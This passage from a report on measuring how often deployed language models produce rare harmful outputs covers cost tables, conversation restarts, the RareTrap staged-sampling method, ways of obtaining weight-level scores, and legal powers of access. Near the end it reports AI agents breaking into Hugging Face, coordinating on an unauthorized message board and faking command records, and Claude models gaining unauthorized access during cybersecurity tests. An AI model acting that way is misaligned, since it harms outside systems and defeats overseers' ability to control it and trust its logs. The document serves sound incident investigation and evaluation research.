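Estimating a failure rate by counting failures requires only the text of the replies. In the dose case, 1.5 million calls have a 95% chance of producing at least one dangerous dose. If they produce none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate. The table shows the cost of those calls at the discounted batch rates listed by Anthropic and in OpenAI's *Pricing*, assuming a 500-token prompt and a 60-token reply. The last column adds 500 tokens of hidden reasoning per reply, which providers bill as output.

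| Model | Batch price per million tokens (input / output) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.05 / $0.25 | $60 | $248 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1 / $5 | $1,200 | $4,950 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $2,400 | $9,900 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $4,800 | $19,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $6,000 | $24,750 |

The dose assistant doesn't reason before it answers, but an investigator may not be able to turn reasoning off in a newer model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 always determines when and how much it thinks. The lowest reasoning setting in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is "low".

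Long hidden instructions can cost more than the replies. If the operator's instructions were 10,000 tokens long, sending them 1.5 million times to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $60,000 at the batch rate. Anthropic charges a fortieth of the normal input price for text that its servers have recently stored, so the cost would fall to about $1,500 if nearly every request could reuse the stored copy.

At these prices, a newspaper or a university group could afford to measure a failure rate of one in a million. Measuring the dose rate to within 10% takes 50 million calls, which would cost $2,000 on Haiku 5.5 without reasoning and $825,000 on GPT-6 Astra with reasoning. If a failure happens once in a billion replies, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 3 billion calls, which would cost between $120,000 and $50 million. For a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 calls are plenty, and they cost $132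 on Claude Fable 5.2 with reasoning.

### Restarting replies and conversations

Splitting doesn't need probability ratios, because every token comes from the target model. If an API accepts prefill, an investigator can request partial replies of 20 tokens, score them, and have the model continue each of the most worrying ones several times. The investigator should cut the text between tokens, because a cut in the middle of a word can force the model to continue from a token sequence it would rarely write.

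The saving may be small or absent. With Weighted Ensemble, an outsider would have to group partial replies by their text alone. In Liu and colleagues' toxic-story test, grouping by score alone was less precise than counting.

The question is mostly theoretical for the leading models, because Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both reject prefill. Anthropic recommends using system prompt instructions instead. These work for controlling format but not for splitting, because adding an instruction changes the prompt. Hosts of open-weight models may accept prefill, but an investigator can download those models and score replies exactly.

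Restarting a whole conversation is easier, because each request can include the conversation so far. A program can send the same history many times and collect a new reply each time, so every turn can serve as a stage for splitting.

Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous dose at the end of a three-turn conversation. In the first turn, it calls the medicine mild 2% of the time. It then fails to ask the patient's age in 1% of those conversations, and gives a dangerous dose in 1% of the ones that remain. The failure rate is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. With N runs per stage, the relative variance is

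(49 + 99 + 99)/N = 247/N

Reaching a 10% error therefore takes 24,700 runs per stage, or 74,100 calls in total, if the surviving conversations at each stage have similar chances of failing later. On Claude Fable 5.2 with reasoning, this would cost a little over $1,000, compared with about $2 million for counting failures in 50 million complete conversations. The investigator also needs a program to play the user after the first turn, and the result depends on how realistic that program is.

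Hidden reasoning complicates restarts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's API returns a model's reasoning as encrypted blocks, which developers send back with each new message. On Claude Fable 5.2, the API returns an error if anything before a block has changed. Splitting still works because it repeats conversations unedited. But an investigator who replaces a suspect sentence in an earlier turn, to see whether the failure becomes less likely, has to drop the reasoning that followed it.

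Replaying a user's conversation from a different account can fail without warning. On Claude Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the API removes reasoning that came from an unlinked account and answers anyway, so the investigator would be measuring the model's behavior without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic says this restriction makes it harder to train rival models on Claude's reasoning and prevents leaked transcripts from exposing private information. It is also a reason for an outside investigator to ask the operator to run the test from the original account. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a related change in GPT-6.2, which handles preserved reasoning differently when a developer edits the start of a conversation.

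### Staged sampling over prompts

RareTrap applies splitting to the prompt, so it doesn't need to restart anything. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduced it in September 2026. The method has to alter a prompt slightly and know how probable the altered version is. No formula gives that probability for real users' prompts, so RareTrap constructs its own distribution of prompts with the help of a surrogate, a language model whose weights are available:

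1. Draw a list of 200 random numbers, z, from a standard normal distribution.
2. Turn z into 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space, in which every token of the vocabulary has a position. Point number ℓ is μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z, where μ is the average position of the tokens, C describes how they spread around it, and Q and R_ℓ are random matrices that stay fixed throughout.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token, join the 40 tokens into a prompt, and send it to the target model.
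4. Score the reply. The experiments used its length in tokens or a measure of how much it repeats itself.
5. After 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 with the highest scores. Make small random changes to their lists of numbers, in a way that preserves the normal distribution, and accept a change only if the new reply still scores above the cut-off. This takes 900 new calls per stage.
6. Repeat step 5 until at least a tenth of a batch counts as failures. If this happens in batch m, the estimate is 0.1^(m−1) times the fraction of that batch that failed.

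For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the longest tenth of the first replies were at least 1,425 tokens long. In the next batch, 18.2% of replies reached 20,000 tokens, which counted as failure. The estimated failure rate was 0.1 × 0.182, or 1.8%, from 1,900 calls.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models and used Amazon's cloud service to test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives some of their estimates of the probability that a reply has at least 20,000 tokens. The surrogate was either the target model or Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, depending on the column.

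| Target model | Target as surrogate | Calls | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 200 | 0.93% | 2,800 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 200 | 1.8% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 2,800 | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | Not possible | | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Not possible | | 0.034% | 3,700 |

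The estimates from as few as 200 evaluations highlighted in the paper's abstract used no staged sampling. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused a failure, the software reported the fraction and stopped, as it did in 16 of the 40 open-weight tests. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 better shows what the stages add. Among 3,700 ordinary draws, only about one reply would have reached 20,000 tokens. If the altered prompts were independent of each other, the estimate would have a relative error of about 17%, and counting failures among ordinary draws would take about 100,000 calls to match it. But altered prompts resemble the ones they came from, so the real saving is smaller.

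The researchers stress that these percentages are controlled reference measurements, not estimates of how often users see such replies in deployment. This is partly because the estimates depend on the surrogate. In the table, changing only the surrogate changed the estimate for Nemotron Nano by a factor of almost 60. The prompts are also 40-token strings chosen by geometry, and few users would type anything like them. A prompt distribution like this is useful for comparing models or checking whether a new version has improved.

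The evidence for accuracy is also limited. In four test cases, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that those cases cover. They also say that ties between scores can bias the estimate and that their software doesn't correct for this.

Ties would stop RareTrap from working on the original dose case. Almost every reply states the same safe dose, so the top tenth of the first batch would score no higher than the rest, and the cut-off could not rise. The method is better suited to failures that vary by degree. To estimate a rate for real users, an investigator would still have to replace the constructed prompts with a realistic distribution, such as a template weighted by the operator's logs.

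### Showing that an output is possible

Some disputes don't depend on how often a model produces an output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) tested whether four commercial models could reproduce copyrighted books, without access to log-probabilities. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue until it refused, it signalled the end of the book, or they reached their limit on requests. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches.

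For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The Gemini and Grok models complied directly, while the other two refused at first. Most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

These percentages are shares of a book, not probabilities. Each comes from a single run, using the settings that produced the most text for that model. The researchers warn against using the results to compare the models' overall risk. In their study of open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues could tell whether a passage had a probability of 50% or 0.1%, but the API experiment doesn't give a probability for any passage.

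When a long run reproduces nearly all of a book, most of the book's passages must have been very likely under the settings of that run, though not necessarily under the settings that ordinary users have. The Harry Potter book contains roughly 2,000 passages of 50 tokens, and if each had only a one-in-1,000 chance of coming out correctly, reproducing nearly all of them would be next to impossible. It is harder to interpret a run that reproduces only a small share of the book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which is evidence about its safeguards but not about how much of the book it had memorized.

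A court may care most about whether a model can produce a given output at all. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in two American copyright cases noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books. Text from an API can supply such evidence, and can do so in the dose case too if a company denies that its assistant could ever recommend a dangerous amount.

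### Testing the whole system

Weights alone don't determine what reaches the user, because a filter may block some of the model's replies. Suppose the model writes a dangerous dose in 2 × 10⁻⁶ of its replies, and a filter blocks 95% of those. The rate that reaches users is then 10⁻⁷, which at 50 million replies a month means five dangerous doses instead of 100. Counting through the API estimates this lower rate, while exact scoring and importance sampling would both give the higher one unless the investigator also ran the filter.

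Safety filters can substantially change a measured failure rate. In the RareTrap tests, the provider's filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If none of the blocked prompts counted as failures, the failure rate among the prompts that got through was almost four times the reported rate. The tests also showed that when GPT-5.4 reached the length limit, it had nearly always used all of its tokens on hidden reasoning, so a customer would have received no visible text.

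The system may contain more than one model. When Claude Fable 5.2's safety classifiers decline a request, Anthropic's API can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 if the developer has turned this on. A harmful reply from a product with this setting might therefore have come from one of the older models, in which case an investigator using the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 would be scoring the wrong model.

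Testing through the API captures all of this only if the investigator's requests follow the same path as the user's. A direct call to the provider includes the provider's filters but omits the operator's instructions, documents and additional checks. Sending the prompts through the product itself is better, if the operator allows it.

A live system can change during a test. OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" in August, October and November 2026, and says it will keep doing so. According to Google (2026), requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash since October. Requests to the old name still work, so a program that doesn't check which model answered would count the new model's responses as the old model's. Behavior can also change while the model's name stays the same. In September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed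 images and advised customers to rerun their evaluations.

Providers published these changes, but they may not publish every change to a filter or hidden setting. An investigator can watch for unannounced changes by sending the same harmless prompt 1,000 times a day during the count. If a certain wording normally appears in 30% of the replies, chance will rarely move that share by more than three percentage points, so a jump to 36% suggests a change. This check would cost about $13 a day on Claude Fable 5.2. It won't catch a change that affects only the rare failure, such as a new filter for medical doses.

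The table compares what an investigator can learn at each level of access. The lowest practical rates are rough estimates that assume replies as short as those in the dose case.

| Access | Question it can answer | Lowest practical rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, counting | How often does this prompt fail in the live system? | About 10⁻⁶ | The system may change during the count |
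| Text only, restarting conversations | How often does a failure that develops over several turns happen? | Perhaps 10⁻⁶, with no published test | Edits or a change of account can remove hidden reasoning |
| Text only, staged prompts | How often does a graded failure happen across constructed prompts? | About 10⁻⁴ | The prompts are not those of real users |
| Text with some log-probabilities | How likely is a dangerous token at a given point in a reply? | The probability of the last token on the list | Mostly older models, and only for text the model has just written |
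| Prefill | How often does the failure follow a particular opening? | About 10⁻⁶ for each opening | Several leading models reject it |
| Weight access | How probable was this exact reply, and how often does the prompt fail? | No limit for one reply; for failure rates, checked to about 10⁻⁴ with a judge and 10⁻⁹ for single tokens | Leaves out filters, and a proposal can miss some kinds of failure |

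## Obtaining weight-level measurements in an investigation

An investigator can learn how probable a harmful reply was without a copy of the model's weights, as long as someone who has the weights runs a few computations and passes on the results. These results can be very small. For the dose reply, they are 60 log-probabilities.

### What to ask for

Four computations are enough for most of the methods described so far.

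| Computation | The investigator supplies | The developer returns | Use in the dose case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a supplied output | The full context, the reply's token numbers and the decoding settings | The log-probability of each token | Finding the probability of the reply the user received |
| Sample with the incident's settings | The context and the number of runs | Replies, with log-probabilities | Counting failures, or averaging the probability of a dangerous number |
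| Continue from a chosen point | The context and the start of a reply or reasoning trace | Continuations | Splitting, and finding where the reply turned harmful |
| Sample from a less safe variant | The context and examples of the failure | Replies, with each one's log-probability under both models | Importance sampling |

The request must also specify the version of the weights, because scoring under the wrong configuration can give an answer wrong by orders of magnitude. Some methods use hidden states or blend two models' scores, and the developer can also run these in its own software without releasing the weights.

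### Taking a copy or working on the developer's machines

With a copy of the weights, the investigator can run any test in private, without relying on the developer's staff. Developers strongly object to this because anyone who stole the file would have the model permanently and could train away its refusals, and a rival could study its design. The investigator can offer to keep the copy on an isolated machine and accept penalties for a leak, but every extra copy adds some risk, and none of the four computations requires one. A copy may also not be enough, since the investigator would have to rebuild the software that ran the model.

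If the investigator works on the developer's machines, the weights stay where they are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

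This arrangement still exposes trade secrets to the visitors. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It shows this material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. But readers may not be able to check those conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

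A probability should be easier to publish than the details needed to repeat the calculation, since a rival could learn almost nothing about how to train a model from a log-probability of −27.6. The operator's hidden instructions, the number format and the inference engine are among those details, and they are more sensitive. Before starting, the investigator should agree with the developer in writing on which of them the report may include.

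### Using a scoring service

The developer could instead run a private service that accepts tokens and settings from named investigators and returns probabilities. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, as Charnock and colleagues warn, and a rival could use many of them to train an imitation. The service can reduce both risks by limiting the number of queries and returning only one total per reply. But a total doesn't show which token was improbable, so a reasonable compromise would be to return per-token figures for the recorded reply and totals for all others.

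Scoring is harder to misuse than sampling because the model writes nothing. Someone could still submit two versions of a dangerous recipe to see which gets the higher probability, which is a good reason to restrict access to the service. A less safe variant of the model is riskier because it writes harmful replies on demand. The developer can keep those replies on its own machines, let the investigator read them there, and release only the importance weights and the judge's verdicts.

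The investigator also needs to know which model the service ran. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest provider could substitute a cheaper model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that can detect this from compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations, but someone has to run the claimed model to check the fingerprints.

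A cryptographic proof avoids that problem. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and later proves that a given response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. If proofs of scoring had the same overhead, scoring 1,600 replies with proofs would take as much computation as scoring 112,000 to 152,000 without them, which is still practical. However, if the provider committed to a model only after the incident, the proof couldn't show that this model was the one that failed.

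### Letting the developer do the calculations

Developers have the fewest reasons to object when they do the calculations themselves, because only the results leave the company. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts of the three incidents it studied in depth. In one incident, an internal research model had stopped its attack once it realized that the target was real. It continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the recorded ending may have been lucky, which the transcript alone could not have shown.

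Anthropic also built simulated tests that recreated parts of the incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Simple counting is enough to estimate rates this high.

Even a developer that publishes unflattering results can make mistakes. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, then concluded after more analysis that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its first search of the transcripts also missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic found and disclosed both errors itself, but a company defending a lawsuit might have less reason to look for its own errors. The investigator should at least define failure and choose the judge, and should test the developer's figures.

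### Checking a developer's figures through the API

The investigator can test the figures by asking the developer to score some outputs that are common enough to count through the API. The complete dose reply is far too rare for this, but its opening words are common enough. In the simplified dose case, each ordinary token has a probability of 0.782, so a new reply has a 0.782¹⁰, or 8.6%, chance of beginning with the same ten tokens as the recorded one.

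The developer reports the probabilities of openings of several lengths. The investigator sends the prompt 10,000 times and counts the replies that start with each opening. The counts in the table are invented, and the margins are one standard error. The last column shows what the investigator would expect if the developer had mistakenly scored the openings at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.

| Opening | Correct probability | Expected count | Actual count | Expected count from the mistaken figures |
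|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 tokens | 8.6% | 855 ± 28 | 841 | 2,243 |
| First 20 tokens | 0.73% | 73 ± 9 | 78 | 503 |
| First 28 tokens | 0.10% | 10 ± 3 | 9 | 152 |

The counts fit the correct figures and clearly rule out the mistaken ones. The calls would cost less than $200 on any of the models priced in the previous section. The investigator should keep the counts private until the developer has reported its figures, so that nobody can adjust the figures to match.

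Agreement on the openings is good evidence that the developer used the right prompt and temperature, but it doesn't test the probability of the dangerous number. To test that, the investigator can look for a rewording of the prompt that produces the dangerous number about once in 1,000 replies, then ask the developer to compute the number's probability for that rewording and compare it with how often the number appears in actual replies. A dishonest developer could still falsify only the figure for the original prompt.

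The API also runs the current model. If the developer has updated the model since the incident, the figures and the counts could agree but both describe the wrong version, so the investigator should do the check as soon as possible.

### Powers to demand access

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission broad powers to demand this kind of access. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when it can't get enough information in other ways. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, and providers that refuse access face fines.

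The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the access may include: APIs, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can do, and possibly further. All four computations fit within these terms. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the Commission's access, so that the provider can't see which tests the experts run. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

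The regulation also addresses some of the developers' objections. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment. The Commission must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. A provider that faces a fine can see the documents behind the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond, which gives it time to challenge a probability estimate.

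An injured user can't use these powers, which belong to the Commission. A single dangerous dose might also not count as a systemic risk.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Illinois does require an annual independent audit. The lack of a duty to keep evidence is probably the more serious gap for estimating probabilities. If the developer deletes the token log, the hidden instructions or that version of the weights, a later court order for access may come too late.

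In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) uses the incident to show gaps in these laws. It recommends requiring independent investigations after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specifying what data developers must preserve. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

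Companies have also made voluntary promises. Anthropic says that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge doesn't settle whether an auditor may score a recorded output, so an investigator would still have to negotiate permission.

### What METR could measure after the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what a voluntary arrangement provided. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorized message board that the agents had used to coordinate. They also used about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI gave them for its model GPT-5.6 Sol.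 OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information from the report.

The access METR lists includes neither weights nor log-probabilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, called HPIM in the report, which METR couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted it from research access, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't compute the probability of anything HPIM wrote, or even estimate it by rerunning the model.

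METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% or so. In principle, it could have cut a Sol transcript just before the agent joined the attack, requested the next action 1,000 times, and counted how often the agent joined. This would have worked only if the API accepted the recorded reasoning as input. Sampling further actions would have required a replica of the network and the message board. METR describes using Sol mainly to analyze the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read.

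The transcripts show that 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and that over 90% of them joined in. But these weren't independent runs, because the agents read each other's messages, so the formulas for counting failures don't apply. The figure also doesn't show how often a new batch of agents would set up such a board. The agents had started a different board about five hours before the main one, and OpenAI has described similar boards in training since May, which suggests that they weren't rare. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern.

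With HPIM's weights, an investigator could have computed the probability of the short message that opened the main board, or of an agent's decision to join an attack it had recognized as out of scope. Computing the probability of a whole transcript would be pointless, since many run to millions of tokens and any text that long is extremely improbable.

The transcripts might have been good enough for this. Agents had faked the record of some commands in about 7% of them, but METR found that the technique didn't let an agent see any output that was missing from its transcript. Gaps are a bigger concern, because most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and scoring an output requires everything the model had read before producing it.

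Locking HPIM away was a sensible precaution after it attacked another company. The attack is a strong reason not to let the model run with tools again, but a much weaker reason to refuse exact scoring, in which the model takes no action. If OpenAI still has the encrypted weights, it could run the scoring for an investigator on an isolated machine.

METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Its agreement to investigate the Claude incidents gives it more time and wider access. According to Anthropic, METR has eight weeks, with the option to extend, and can see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic has already rerun the three models it studied in depth, including its internal research model, so METR could ask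 for further reruns that include log-probabilities.
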